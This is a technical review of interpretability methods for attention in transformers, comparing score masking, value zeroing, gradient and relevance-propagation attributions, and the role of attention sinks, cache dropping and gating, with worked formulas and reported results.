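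Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, but found much less head specialization in Llama 3.1 8B. They liken the edit to knockout, but multiplying a weight by 5 after the softmax adds $4\alpha_j v_j$ to the head output and leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged. If the weight was 0.3, it becomes 1.5 and the weights sum to 2.2. Multiplying the numerator by 5 before the softmax would instead raise the weight to 0.68 and lower the others.

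Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that as they increased the factor, the share of correct facts first rose and then fell. At high values, the models became unstable and often gave neither of the two expected answers. Setting the factor to zero deletes the per-token term, so these experiments belong with the measures that keep the other weights fixed.

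### Removing steps from a chain of thought

Reasoning models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how much each step depends on the question and on earlier steps. Their main method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence or step from the text, runs the model on what remains, and records how the log probability of every later step changes. It then fits a linear model that predicts each step's log probability based on which earlier parts are present. When only one part is deleted at a time and the coefficients are not penalized, each coefficient is the leave-one-out effect. A second version also deletes random pairs of parts.

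Wei and colleagues tried a method that needs less compute and edits attention in a single layer. In each head separately, it sets the weights on all the removed tokens to zero and divides the remaining weights by 1 minus the total weight removed. It then adds the layer's residual connection, runs the layer's feed-forward network, and goes directly to the part of the model that predicts the next token. They acknowledge that this leaves out how the removal would change the key and value vectors of later steps.

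To compare methods, they deleted the highest-ranked parts, up to 20% of the total, and measured how far the log probability of a later step fell. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. The table gives results on a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek made the models marked "DS" by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Thought Anchors is an earlier method that masks or deletes each sentence and compares the model's predictions at every later position.

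| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best result from asking a language model | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention edit in one layer | 107.1 | 87.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

The attention edit did poorly even though these figures are for the best layer. Training the shortcut to the output on ten examples helped only for DS-Qwen-14B. These results are weak evidence against score masking itself, because the attention edit differs from deletion in at least three ways: it edits one layer, keeps the other tokens' keys and value vectors, and skips the layers that follow. The comparison does not show which of these differences caused the poor results. The test also favors AttriCoT, because it deletes text from the input, which is exactly how AttriCoT computes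 its scores.

AttriCoT also did best in nearly every comparison on four other datasets. Its scores suggest that the first steps depend heavily on the question, and that this dependence then declines but often rises again in the middle or later part of the output. Wei and colleagues interpret the rise as the model checking its answer against the question, but they have not yet tested this.

### Unfamiliar states, compensation and indirect routes

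Any edit can put a model into a state it would not reach in ordinary use, where its behavior may reveal little about how it normally works. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that setting a whole head's output to zero can produce unusual activations, and that replacing it with its average over a dataset reduces the risk. Score masking does something similar for a single token, because it replaces the token's value vector with the average of the others. The output is still a weighted average of real value vectors, whereas value zeroing leaves an output that is too short. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* supports this argument with its finding that renormalization can reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

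The reply is less convincing for a token with a very large weight. If a head gives 95% of its attention to one token, removing that token multiplies all the other weights by 20, which may give an output that the head seldom produces for any text. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), which studies image models, warns that masking a heavily attended token in a trained model can substantially rescale the remaining attention weights. For such tokens neither edit is clearly more natural, and partly suppressing the token may be a useful check.

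Later layers can also hide the effect of a removal. Zheng and colleagues found that masking the opening marker changed a layer's output more than zeroing its value did, but changed the robot's planned actions less. Later layers may have corrected for the change, or it may have been in a direction they barely use. The results were similar for the first and last tokens of the robot's action plan. Their terms were on average about 1.5 times as long as a typical action token's, but masking both tokens in every layer changed the success rate over 250 trials by +3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to +7.9.

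Any compensation is part of the result if one wants to know whether the model needs a token to give its answer. It is a problem if one wants to know what the token does in one head, but one can avoid it by measuring the removal effect at the head output, before later layers can compensate. Value zeroing and deletion have the same problem when one judges them by the final answer.

Masking a token can also leave in place information that it passed to other tokens earlier. Some of Serrano and Smith's classifiers used an encoder that read the whole text in both directions before the attention layer, and these often kept their original decision until most of the attended items were removed. Models in which each word's vector drew only on its immediate neighbors changed their decision much sooner, and models with no encoder changed sooner still. The bidirectional encoder had apparently spread the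 evidence from a few words across many vectors, so removing a word's vector did not remove its influence.

Geva and colleagues reduce this problem by masking several layers in a row. They argue that a connection is critical if blocking it lowers the probability of the answer, even when some information leaks through elsewhere. Masking "Anna" for every query in every layer changes the other tokens' keys and value vectors from the second layer on, so the formula based on the ordinary run gives the exact effect of removal only in the first layer.

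## Attribution through the softmax with gradients and relevance propagation

When masking a token changes what later layers compute, measuring the effect takes a new run of the model for each token. Gradients take only one forward and one backward pass, and they give the effect of a small change in each attention score. Because the scores are inputs to the softmax, this effect includes the weight that other tokens gain or lose.

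### What a small change in a score does

Raising the score $s_j$ slightly raises token $j$'s own weight and lowers every other weight in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial s_j} = -\alpha_j\,\alpha_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

Multiplying each change by the matching value vector and adding up gives the change in the head output:

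$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j v_j - \alpha_j \sum_k \alpha_k v_k = \alpha_j\,(v_j - o)$$

The removal effect is this vector divided by $1-\alpha_j$, so the derivative points in the same direction but is shorter. It is 90% as long as the removal effect for a token with a weight of 0.1, but only 5% as long for a token with a weight of 0.95. A dominant token's score is so far ahead of the others that lowering it slightly hardly changes the weights, even though removing the token could change the whole output.

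This can change the ranking of tokens. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the removal effects have lengths of 0.95, 0.61 and 0.21. The derivatives have lengths of 0.38, 0.42 and 0.19, so the gradient ranks the second token above the first.

Adding up the derivative while the score falls all the way to minus infinity corrects the error. In terms of the competitor mean, the derivative is

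$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)\,(v_j - o_{-j})$$

As the score falls, the ratios between the other weights do not change, so the competitor mean $o_{-j}$ stays the same. Only the factor $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$ varies, and its integral over the score is $\alpha_j$. The total is therefore $\alpha_j(v_j - o_{-j})$, which is exactly the removal effect.

Only a gradient with respect to the scores includes competition between tokens. The derivative of the head's output with respect to the weight $\alpha_j$, with the other weights held fixed, is just $v_j$. The sensitivity ranking that Serrano and Smith tested on text classifiers used derivatives with respect to the weights.

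### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the model's output, such as the logit of the predicted word, and distributes it backward one layer at a time. The amount that reaches a unit is its relevance. In a linear layer, LRP divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a total of 2, and the unit has a relevance of 4, they receive 6 and −2. These add up to 4, so the total relevance is unchanged, a property called conservation. If it holds in every layer, the relevances of the input tokens sum to the logit.

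In a purely linear network, LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the logit with respect to it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input does not conserve relevance in an attention head. Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to the head output, so that the output's relevance is $g \cdot o$. For a head without bias terms, the relevance of the query, keys and value vectors adds up to

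$$g \cdot o + 2\,g \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j s_j\,(v_j - o)$$

The sum in the second term is the covariance between scores and value vectors under the attention weights. It appears twice because each score is a product of a query and a key, and gradient times input attributes the full score to each. Ali and colleagues expect the covariance to be nonzero in practice, since the scores and value vectors depend on the same tokens. Some heads would then get too much relevance and others too little. Layer normalization causes a worse problem, because gradient times input loses nearly all the relevance there.

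Their remedy, which later papers call CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalization divisor as constants during the backward pass. To write the rule for a head, let $g$ now be the vector whose entries are the relevance of each output entry divided by the entry itself. The value vector of token $j$ then receives

$$R(v_j) = g \cdot (\alpha_j v_j)$$

and the query and keys receive nothing. This is the per-token term again, measured in the direction that matters for the logit. Relevance is conserved because the per-token terms sum to the head output. In code, one only needs to stop the gradient at the weights and the divisors and then run gradient times input as usual.

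Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They started with a sentence made entirely of unknown-word tokens, restored its words from most to least relevant, and measured the average probability of the correct class as they did so. On short movie reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847. Fixing the attention weights raised this to 0.855, fixing the normalization divisor raised it to 0.907, and fixing both raised it to 0.908. On long reviews, fixing the attention weights alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911. Fixing the weights helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant words first and measured how much the output changed. On short reviews, the error fell from 1.78 with only the divisor fixed to 1.56 with both fixed. But most of the improvement came from fixing the divisor, so these results only modestly support ignoring how the weights arise.

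### Sending half the relevance through the weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that constant weights leave the queries and keys without any relevance, so the method cannot explain why a head attended to a token. Their version divides the relevance of each product $\alpha_j v_j$ equally between its two factors:

$$R(v_j) = R(\alpha_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g \cdot (\alpha_j v_j)$$

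It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the scores:

$$R(s_j) = s_j\Big(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k)\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_j\,g \cdot \alpha_j(v_j - o)$$

Finally, each score's relevance goes half to the query and half to the key. The second form of the softmax rule contains the score times the derivative of the head output. Arras and colleagues likewise derive the rule from gradient times input.

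The scores receive only part of the relevance that reached the weights. When every score is zero, the softmax still gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$ that does not come from the scores. Achtibat and colleagues therefore assign the remaining relevance to a hidden constant. Earlier methods assigned all the relevance to the scores, so a score of zero could receive some. The next step divides by that score, and in one example this produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$.

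AttnLRP includes competition, but its result depends on the absolute level of the attention scores, which doesn't affect the head output. In the earlier example, "Anna" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1 in some direction, while the other tokens average 3. The removal effect is −0.4. CP-LRP gives "Anna" +0.2, which has the wrong sign, and the derivative is −0.32. If $g$ is 1 in this direction, AttnLRP gives 0.1 to the value vector and $-0.08\,s_j$ to the key. The total for "Anna" is −0.06 if its score $s_j$ is 2 and +0.26 if it is −2. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the attention weights unchanged, so both cases can have identical weights, outputs and removal effects.

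AttnLRP nevertheless did better than CP-LRP in tests. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's confidence. A larger area means the scores better separate important tokens from unimportant ones. For Llama 2 7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93 on Wikipedia text and 2.50 on movie reviews, against 7.85 and 1.72 for CP-LRP. In one question-answering example about an expedition on Mount Everest, AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct number in the text, whereas CP-LRP's scores were concentrated on the start-of-input marker.

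On a task with known answers, the top-ranked token in Mixtral 8x7b was correct 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. In Flan-T5-XL, the figures were 94% and 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap in Mixtral to its extra nonlinear parts, which include a second softmax that chooses among several feed-forward networks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of how each method treats attention. For standard image models, where the two methods differ little, Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the attention softmax when computing attributions if speed matters.

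### Which version predicts the effect of removing a token?

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes two criticisms of AttnLRP. The first is that the result of equal splitting depends on the order in which a program multiplies. Suppose a model computes $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output and its relevance are 24.

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Relevance of $x_3$ |
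|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function is the same in both cases, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24.

To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model without a softmax to recognize handwritten digits, reaching 85% accuracy. Without a softmax, multiplying queries by keys first or keys by values first gives the same output. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders correlated at only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out scores, found by setting one pixel at a time to zero, were 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both orders, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so a method can be unaffected by the order of multiplication and still disagree with removal. A standard attention head cannot switch between the two orders,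 because the softmax comes between the multiplications. For such heads, the objection shows that the equal split is a convention, but not how large the resulting error is.

Their second objection concerns the softmax rule, which they tested on two 12-layer BERT models trained to classify short reviews (SST) and long reviews (IMDB). They hid one token at a time with the attention mask, which is score masking throughout the model, and recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these changes and each method's scores. The gap in the table is the difference between removing tokens from least to most relevant and removing them in the reverse order. Higher is better in every column.

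| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on short reviews, but its advantage is negligible on long ones. You et al. say that AttnLRP does better when tokens are removed in order, but in their results this holds only for short reviews, and by a small margin. On long reviews, where they removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save computation, CP-LRP has the larger gap.

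Leave-one-out itself has a smaller gap than either version of LRP, and on long reviews its gap is less than half as large. The two measures test different things, because the gap depends on removing many tokens together.

You et al. also switched from AttnLRP to constant weights in only some layers. On short reviews, the switch helped most in the middle and later layers. Using constant weights only in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for constant weights in every layer. Using them only in layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. When only one layer was switched, layer 10 made the largest difference, raising the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32.

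For long reviews, the highest correlation, 0.30, came from constant weights in the first seven, eight or nine layers. Constant weights in just the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. Constant weights in middle-to-late layers therefore have a clear advantage for short reviews, but for long ones the advantage is small and does not extend to the final layers.

### Why constant weights can match a test that changes them

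The attention weights changed when You and colleagues masked a token, so competition was part of the effect that both methods were meant to predict. CP-LRP leaves competition out, and AttnLRP approximates it. A poor approximation can make the predictions worse than leaving competition out would, especially when it also halves the relevance of the value vectors. These results therefore do not show that competition is unimportant.

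You et al. suggest two reasons why the softmax rule fails. One is that a softmax with equal scores weights all tokens equally by default, and LRP would then give them all equal relevance, including tokens that do not matter. This explanation does not fit AttnLRP's rule, which multiplies by the score and so gives no relevance to a score of zero. When the scores are equal but not zero, the relevance still depends on how each value vector differs from the output.

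You et al. also suggest that the gradient is not very informative when the scores are large but similar, because the attention then looks flat while removing a token can still have a large effect. Within one head, however, the gradient is closest to the removal effect when attention is flat. With 20 equally weighted tokens, it points in the same direction as the removal effect and is 95% as long. Multiplying the derivative by the score seems a more likely source of error, since this can enlarge the derivative or reverse its sign. Multiplying by $1/(1-\alpha_j)$ instead of $s_j$ would give the exact removal effect for that head. They did not test such a rule, but they propose treating a larger part of the attention computation as a single unit, which could avoid both the arbitrary split and the error from the softmax.

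The correlations are also too low to settle the matter. Even CP-LRP's correlation of 0.52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variance in the leave-one-out scores unexplained. You and colleagues note that their results cover only BERT and a simple attention network, and that masking may put the model into an unfamiliar state. In their comparison, Arras and colleagues found that constant weights did better in GPT-2 but worse in Llama 3. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing LRP methods for transformers fail to conserve relevance because they give none to the signals that encode each token's position.

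### From attention scores to features

Other researchers leave the value vectors aside and ask why a head attended where it did. Before the softmax, this question has an exact answer. The vectors at the query position and at source token $j$ are sums of parts, such as features or the outputs of earlier components. If these parts are $a_m$ and $b_{jn}$, and we leave out bias terms and positional encoding, the score is

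$$s_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m \sum_n (a_m W_Q) \cdot (b_{jn} W_K)$$

Each term is the amount that one pair of parts adds to the score. Kamath and colleagues trace scores back to features in this way. In an example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), heads attend from the eighth position of a text to the fifth, and the main contributions on the key side come from features at the fifth position related to "large" and "opposite". Because the score is linear in the query, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) can calculate how much of the score the known features explain and how much they don't.

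But a component can add a lot to a token's score without increasing that token's attention weight. Suppose a head can attend only to "Anna" and "Clara". One component adds 3 to both scores, and another subtracts 2 from Anna's. The scores are then 1 for Anna and 3 for Clara, so Clara receives 88% of the attention. Splitting Clara's score by component credits all of it to the first component, which has no effect on the weights because it raises both scores equally. Clara receives more than half of the attention only because the second component lowers Anna's score.

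### Integrated gradients on one attention weight

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) looked for the low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a particular token, using a linear substitute for the attention weight. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) replaced that substitute with the actual softmax and called the method ACC++.

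ACC++ first breaks the product of the query and key matrices into pairs of directions, one for the query position and one for the source tokens. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. Signal $i$ adds an amount $C_{ij}$ to the score of each token $j$, and the contributions of all the signals sum to the actual scores. To explain the weight on token $s$, the method multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ all $n$ tokens have the same weight, and at $t=1$ they have their observed weights. If $p_j(t)$ is the weight of token $j$ along the way, signal $i$ receives

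$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

The expression in parentheses is the amount the signal adds to the score of token $s$ minus the average amount it adds to the scores, so a signal that raises every score equally gets zero. The amounts for all the signals add up to $\alpha_s - 1/n$, the difference between the token's weight and an equal share. In the example with two names, the first component gets 0 and the second gets 0.38, the whole difference between 0.88 and 0.5.

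ACC++ uses integrated gradients only to rank the signals. It then removes them in that order, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the weight on token $s$ falls below a threshold, which was 2.5 times an equal share in the main experiments. The final set is therefore sufficient by direct calculation, but the ranking doesn't guarantee that it is the smallest possible set. Franco and colleagues remove a source-side signal from every source token at once, so the edit differs from removing a token.

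Repeating this for earlier heads gives a graph of how the model reached its answer. For prompts that require repeating the right one of two names, the average graph for Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 components and 7,086 connections under the older method to 87 components and 215 connections. In GPT-2 Small, it shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 and 154. Both methods found mostly the same main components as earlier experiments. Some of the reduction comes from ACC++'s narrower definition of candidate signals rather than its handling of the softmax, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

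Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal in a few words and checked whether the description fit texts that activate the signal better than it fit random texts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Removing selected signals often changed performance on the names task, while barely altering the residual stream vectors.

The ranking and the threshold don't depend on the value vectors. Two tokens with the same pattern of scores get the same explanation, even if one adds a long vector to the head's output and the other adds almost nothing.

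## Tokens that receive much attention but supply almost nothing

A token can add nothing to a head's output and still have a large effect on it. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value vector of zero. Its per-token term is zero, so norm-based analysis and contribution weights give it zero, and value zeroing changes nothing. But masking its attention score multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. Since the other tokens supply the whole output $o$, the output becomes $5o$, and the removal effect is $o - 5o = -4o$.

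Attention sinks come close to this case. About 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have one, according to MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*. Sinks' value vectors are short but not zero. *One Token Is Enough* measured them in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. At these averages, a LLaDA sink with a weight of 0.8 would contribute a term of length 1.9, while an ordinary token with a weight of 0.2 would contribute one of length 1.5.

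### Why a small output calls for a sink

The model adds each head's output to the residual stream, so a head leaves a position's vector almost unchanged only if its output is small. It cannot get a small output by lowering all its weights, because they sum to 1. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, derive how much attention must then go to a token with a short value vector. Suppose this vector has length at most $c_0$, and every other value vector extends at least $c_1$ in one shared direction. If the token has weight $p$, the output extends at least $(1-p)c_1 - p\,c_0$ in that direction. For the output to be no longer than $\delta$, the weight must satisfy

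$$p \ge \frac{c_1 - \delta}{c_0 + c_1}$$

With $c_0 = 0.2$, $c_1 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, at least 75% of the attention must go to the sink. This bound requires the shared direction, because without it the head could spread its attention over tokens whose value vectors cancel. Later tokens in Llama 3.1 8B share a direction only weakly, so the bound is more useful for explaining why a sink helps than for predicting how much attention it gets.

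A sink is most useful if every query can attend to it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, suggest that this is why the sink is usually the first token, the only one that all later positions can attend to. Models distinguish the first token in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned offset in the queries, the first feed-forward network's response to the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakens, removes or moves the sink. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, gave several models texts that repeated a single word. GPT-2 kept its sink, but Llama 2 lost it. Llama 2 encodes only the distances between tokens, so in such a text the first token has the same vector as every other token in every layer.

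### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

Xiao and colleagues found attention sinks while trying to save memory. A language model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with the text. The obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent tokens. Dropping a token from the cache has the same effect on every later query as masking that token's score in all heads and layers.

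When Llama-2-13B processed a book of 65,000 tokens with only the last 1,024 tokens kept in the cache, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The table gives perplexity for other models by the number of initial tokens kept. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

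| Initial tokens kept | Llama-2-7B | Falcon-7B | MPT-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,359.95 | 17.90 | 460.29 | 21.62 |
| 1 | 11.88 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 11.95 |
| 2 | 10.51 | 12.12 | 15.00 | 12.09 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 12.12 | 14.99 | 12.09 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax denominator, which loses much of its total when the first tokens are removed. If those tokens held 71% of the attention, for example, every other weight would become 3.4 times as large. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because dropping a token also removes its value vector. Keeping the keys and zeroing the value vectors would have separated the two effects. The damage also varies widely among models, from a collapse in Llama to a moderate loss in Falcon.

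The remedy, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens in the cache along with the recent ones. It let models process texts of four million tokens without further training, although the models could still use only the tokens in the cache.

### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that sinks are unavoidable for at least one task. The task is based on the behavior of heads that other researchers found in language models. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2 7B, is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

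In Ran-Milo's task, each input has an opening marker, one trigger token at a random later position, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the marker. At every other position it must output zero. The marker carries no content. Each entry of the other tokens' content is drawn independently from a continuous distribution with bounded density.

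The first theorem covers models with a single softmax attention layer. As the model's worst-case error approaches zero, the weight on the opening marker must approach 1 at every position except the trigger, with probability approaching 1. To see why, suppose an ordinary token kept a noticeable share of the attention at one of these positions. The output there has to be almost zero, so the token's value vector would have to be almost zero too. (Ran-Milo uses shorter inputs to rule out several vectors cancelling.) But a token has the same value vector whichever position attends to it, and the average computed at the trigger depends on that vector, so it can't be almost zero.

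The result is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions other than the trigger. A third theorem covers attention that replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, then divides by the number of tokens. These weights need not sum to 1, and a single layer can solve the task exactly with no attention on the marker. Small trained models behaved as the theorems predict.

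Zeroing the marker's value vector would hardly change the head's output in this task. At an ordinary position, the marker has nearly all the weight and the output is nearly zero, so that vector must already be nearly zero. Masking the marker's score would shift its weight to the other tokens, and the output would generally be far from zero. Masking therefore shows that the marker keeps the other tokens out of the output.

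The proof covers models made only of attention layers, so it applies less directly to large language models, where a feed-forward network might cancel an unwanted output. It also does not show how many heads in real models perform tasks of this kind.

### Two edits to the first token of a robot's input

Zheng and colleagues studied a model that controls a robot in a simulated kitchen. The value vector of the model's opening marker is short but still matters. In layer 1, the marker receives 78% of the attention, and its value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for words.

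Let $B$ be what the marker adds to a layer's attention output across all heads, and let $C$ be what the other tokens add when they take over the marker's attention weight. Value zeroing changes the output by $-B$, and score masking changes it by $C - B$. Masking would leave the output unchanged if $C$ equaled $B$, but Zheng and colleagues found that masking changed it nearly twice as much on average as zeroing. This makes masking's smaller effect on the planned actions harder to explain.

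| Measure | Value zeroing | Score masking |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the attention output of a layer | 2.96 | 5.67 |
| Median change in the planned actions | 0.238 | 0.036 |
| Change in task success, in percentage points | +13.2 | +3.6 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in success | +7.0 to +19.4 | −1.5 to +8.7 |

The first row excludes queries for which the marker has more than 99.99% of the attention in any head, because computing $C$ would then mean dividing by a number close to zero. Zheng and colleagues kept 97.2% of queries overall but only about half in layer 1, where the marker gets the most attention. For the excluded queries, masking would replace the marker's short vector with an average of much longer ones in at least one head, so the true figure for masking is probably higher than 5.67.

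The marker seems to supply a nearly constant vector that the rest of the network depends on. When Zheng and colleagues replaced its value vector with one from another situation, the planned actions hardly changed (median change 0.003), and the success rate over 250 trials stayed the same. The network's dependence on this vector would explain why zeroing it has a large effect, but not why masking has a small one, since masking removes the same vector and changes the layer's output more. Zheng and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism. The size of an edit's effect on one layer is evidently a poor predictor of its effect on the model's final behavior.

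An edit can change the actions greatly without doing harm. Zeroing the vector raised the number of successful trials from 107 to 140 out of 250. In a second run, zeroing it raised success by only 6.0 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 11.8, and halving it raised success by 5.6 points. On five reversed tasks, such as closing a cabinet instead of opening it, the gain was 7.6 points. Some improvement therefore seems real for this model, but its size is uncertain, partly because repeating a run with identical settings changes the outcome of 7% to 11% of trials. The gain may also be specific to this trained version, in which scaling the marker's vector changed the size of the robot's movements. A second version showed no such relation.

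### Adding a term to the denominator

A head has less need of a sink if its weights can sum to less than 1. They can in gpt-oss, where the extra term in each head's denominator is $e^{b}$ for a learned number $b$:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that this lets a head attend to no token at all. In effect, $b$ is the score of an imaginary token, whose weight the model discards without rescaling the others, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes. Unlike a real sink's score, $b$ is the same for every query, though the imaginary token's weight still depends on the real tokens' scores.

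Masking token $j$ removes $e^{s_j}$ from the denominator, which leaves a fraction $1-\tilde{\alpha}_j$ of it. The output becomes

$$o_{-j} = \frac{o - \tilde{\alpha}_j v_j}{1 - \tilde{\alpha}_j}$$

This has the same form as for the ordinary softmax, but when a token is masked, part of its weight now passes to the extra term, which adds nothing to the output. Suppose the extra term has a weight of 0.8 and "Anna" and "Clara" have 0.1 each. Masking "Anna" raises the weight of "Clara" only to 0.11. If the value vectors are equally long, the gap between the per-token term for "Anna" and the effect of removing it is 11% of that per-token term's length. Without the extra term, the names would have weights of 0.5 each, masking "Anna" would double the weight of "Clara", and the gap would be 100%.

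*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the same design equals an ordinary softmax multiplied by a gate. If $Z$ is the sum of $e^{s_k}$ over the actual tokens, then

$$\tilde{\alpha}_j = \alpha_j\,\frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}}$$

Masking "Anna" doubles the ordinary weight of "Clara" from 0.5 to 1, but it also lowers $Z$ and so reduces the gate from 0.2 to 0.11, which nearly cancels the increase. Removing the extra term would set the gate to 1 and make the output five times as long, exactly as with the zero-valued token at the start of this section. Measures that score only the tokens of the text would miss this effect.

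Ran-Milo's proof also applies to other kinds of attention if the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises another token's weight. The extra term breaks the first condition because it can make the sum as small as necessary. In practice, it may only partly replace the sink. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with $b$ fixed at zero. Its perplexity was 19.90 when the cache kept one initial token and 18.01 when it kept four, so it still relied on several initial tokens. A model trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text needed only that token to reach 18.01.

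Fu and colleagues change the weights after the softmax instead. With their initial setting, a head attending to $n$ tokens subtracts $1/n$ from each weight and sets any negative result to zero. The removal formula no longer holds after this change. Suppose five tokens have softmax weights of 0.6, 0.16, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. After subtracting 0.2, only the first has any weight left. Masking the first token raises the second's softmax weight to 0.4, so if the amount subtracted stays the same, the second keeps a weight of 0.2. Value zeroing would have given the second token a score of zero, because it contributed nothing before the masking.

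### Gating the output

Another design leaves the softmax alone and scales what comes out of it. The model computes a gate $g$, with entries between 0 and 1, from the vector at the query position and multiplies it into the head output:

$$o' = g \odot o$$

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that a head with a gate can do almost nothing without sending its attention to an empty token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a 2025 result in which a separate gate for each head reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found a smaller drop, from 31.6% to 26.1%, in models about ten thousand times smaller. That drop is weak evidence of an effect, because the paper's three ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%.

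Gates can also lower accuracy, as *One Token Is Enough* found in diffusion models built from existing language models. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model scored 65.5% on a set of easy science questions with neither change, 53.0% with a gate, and 68.2% with a dedicated sink token.

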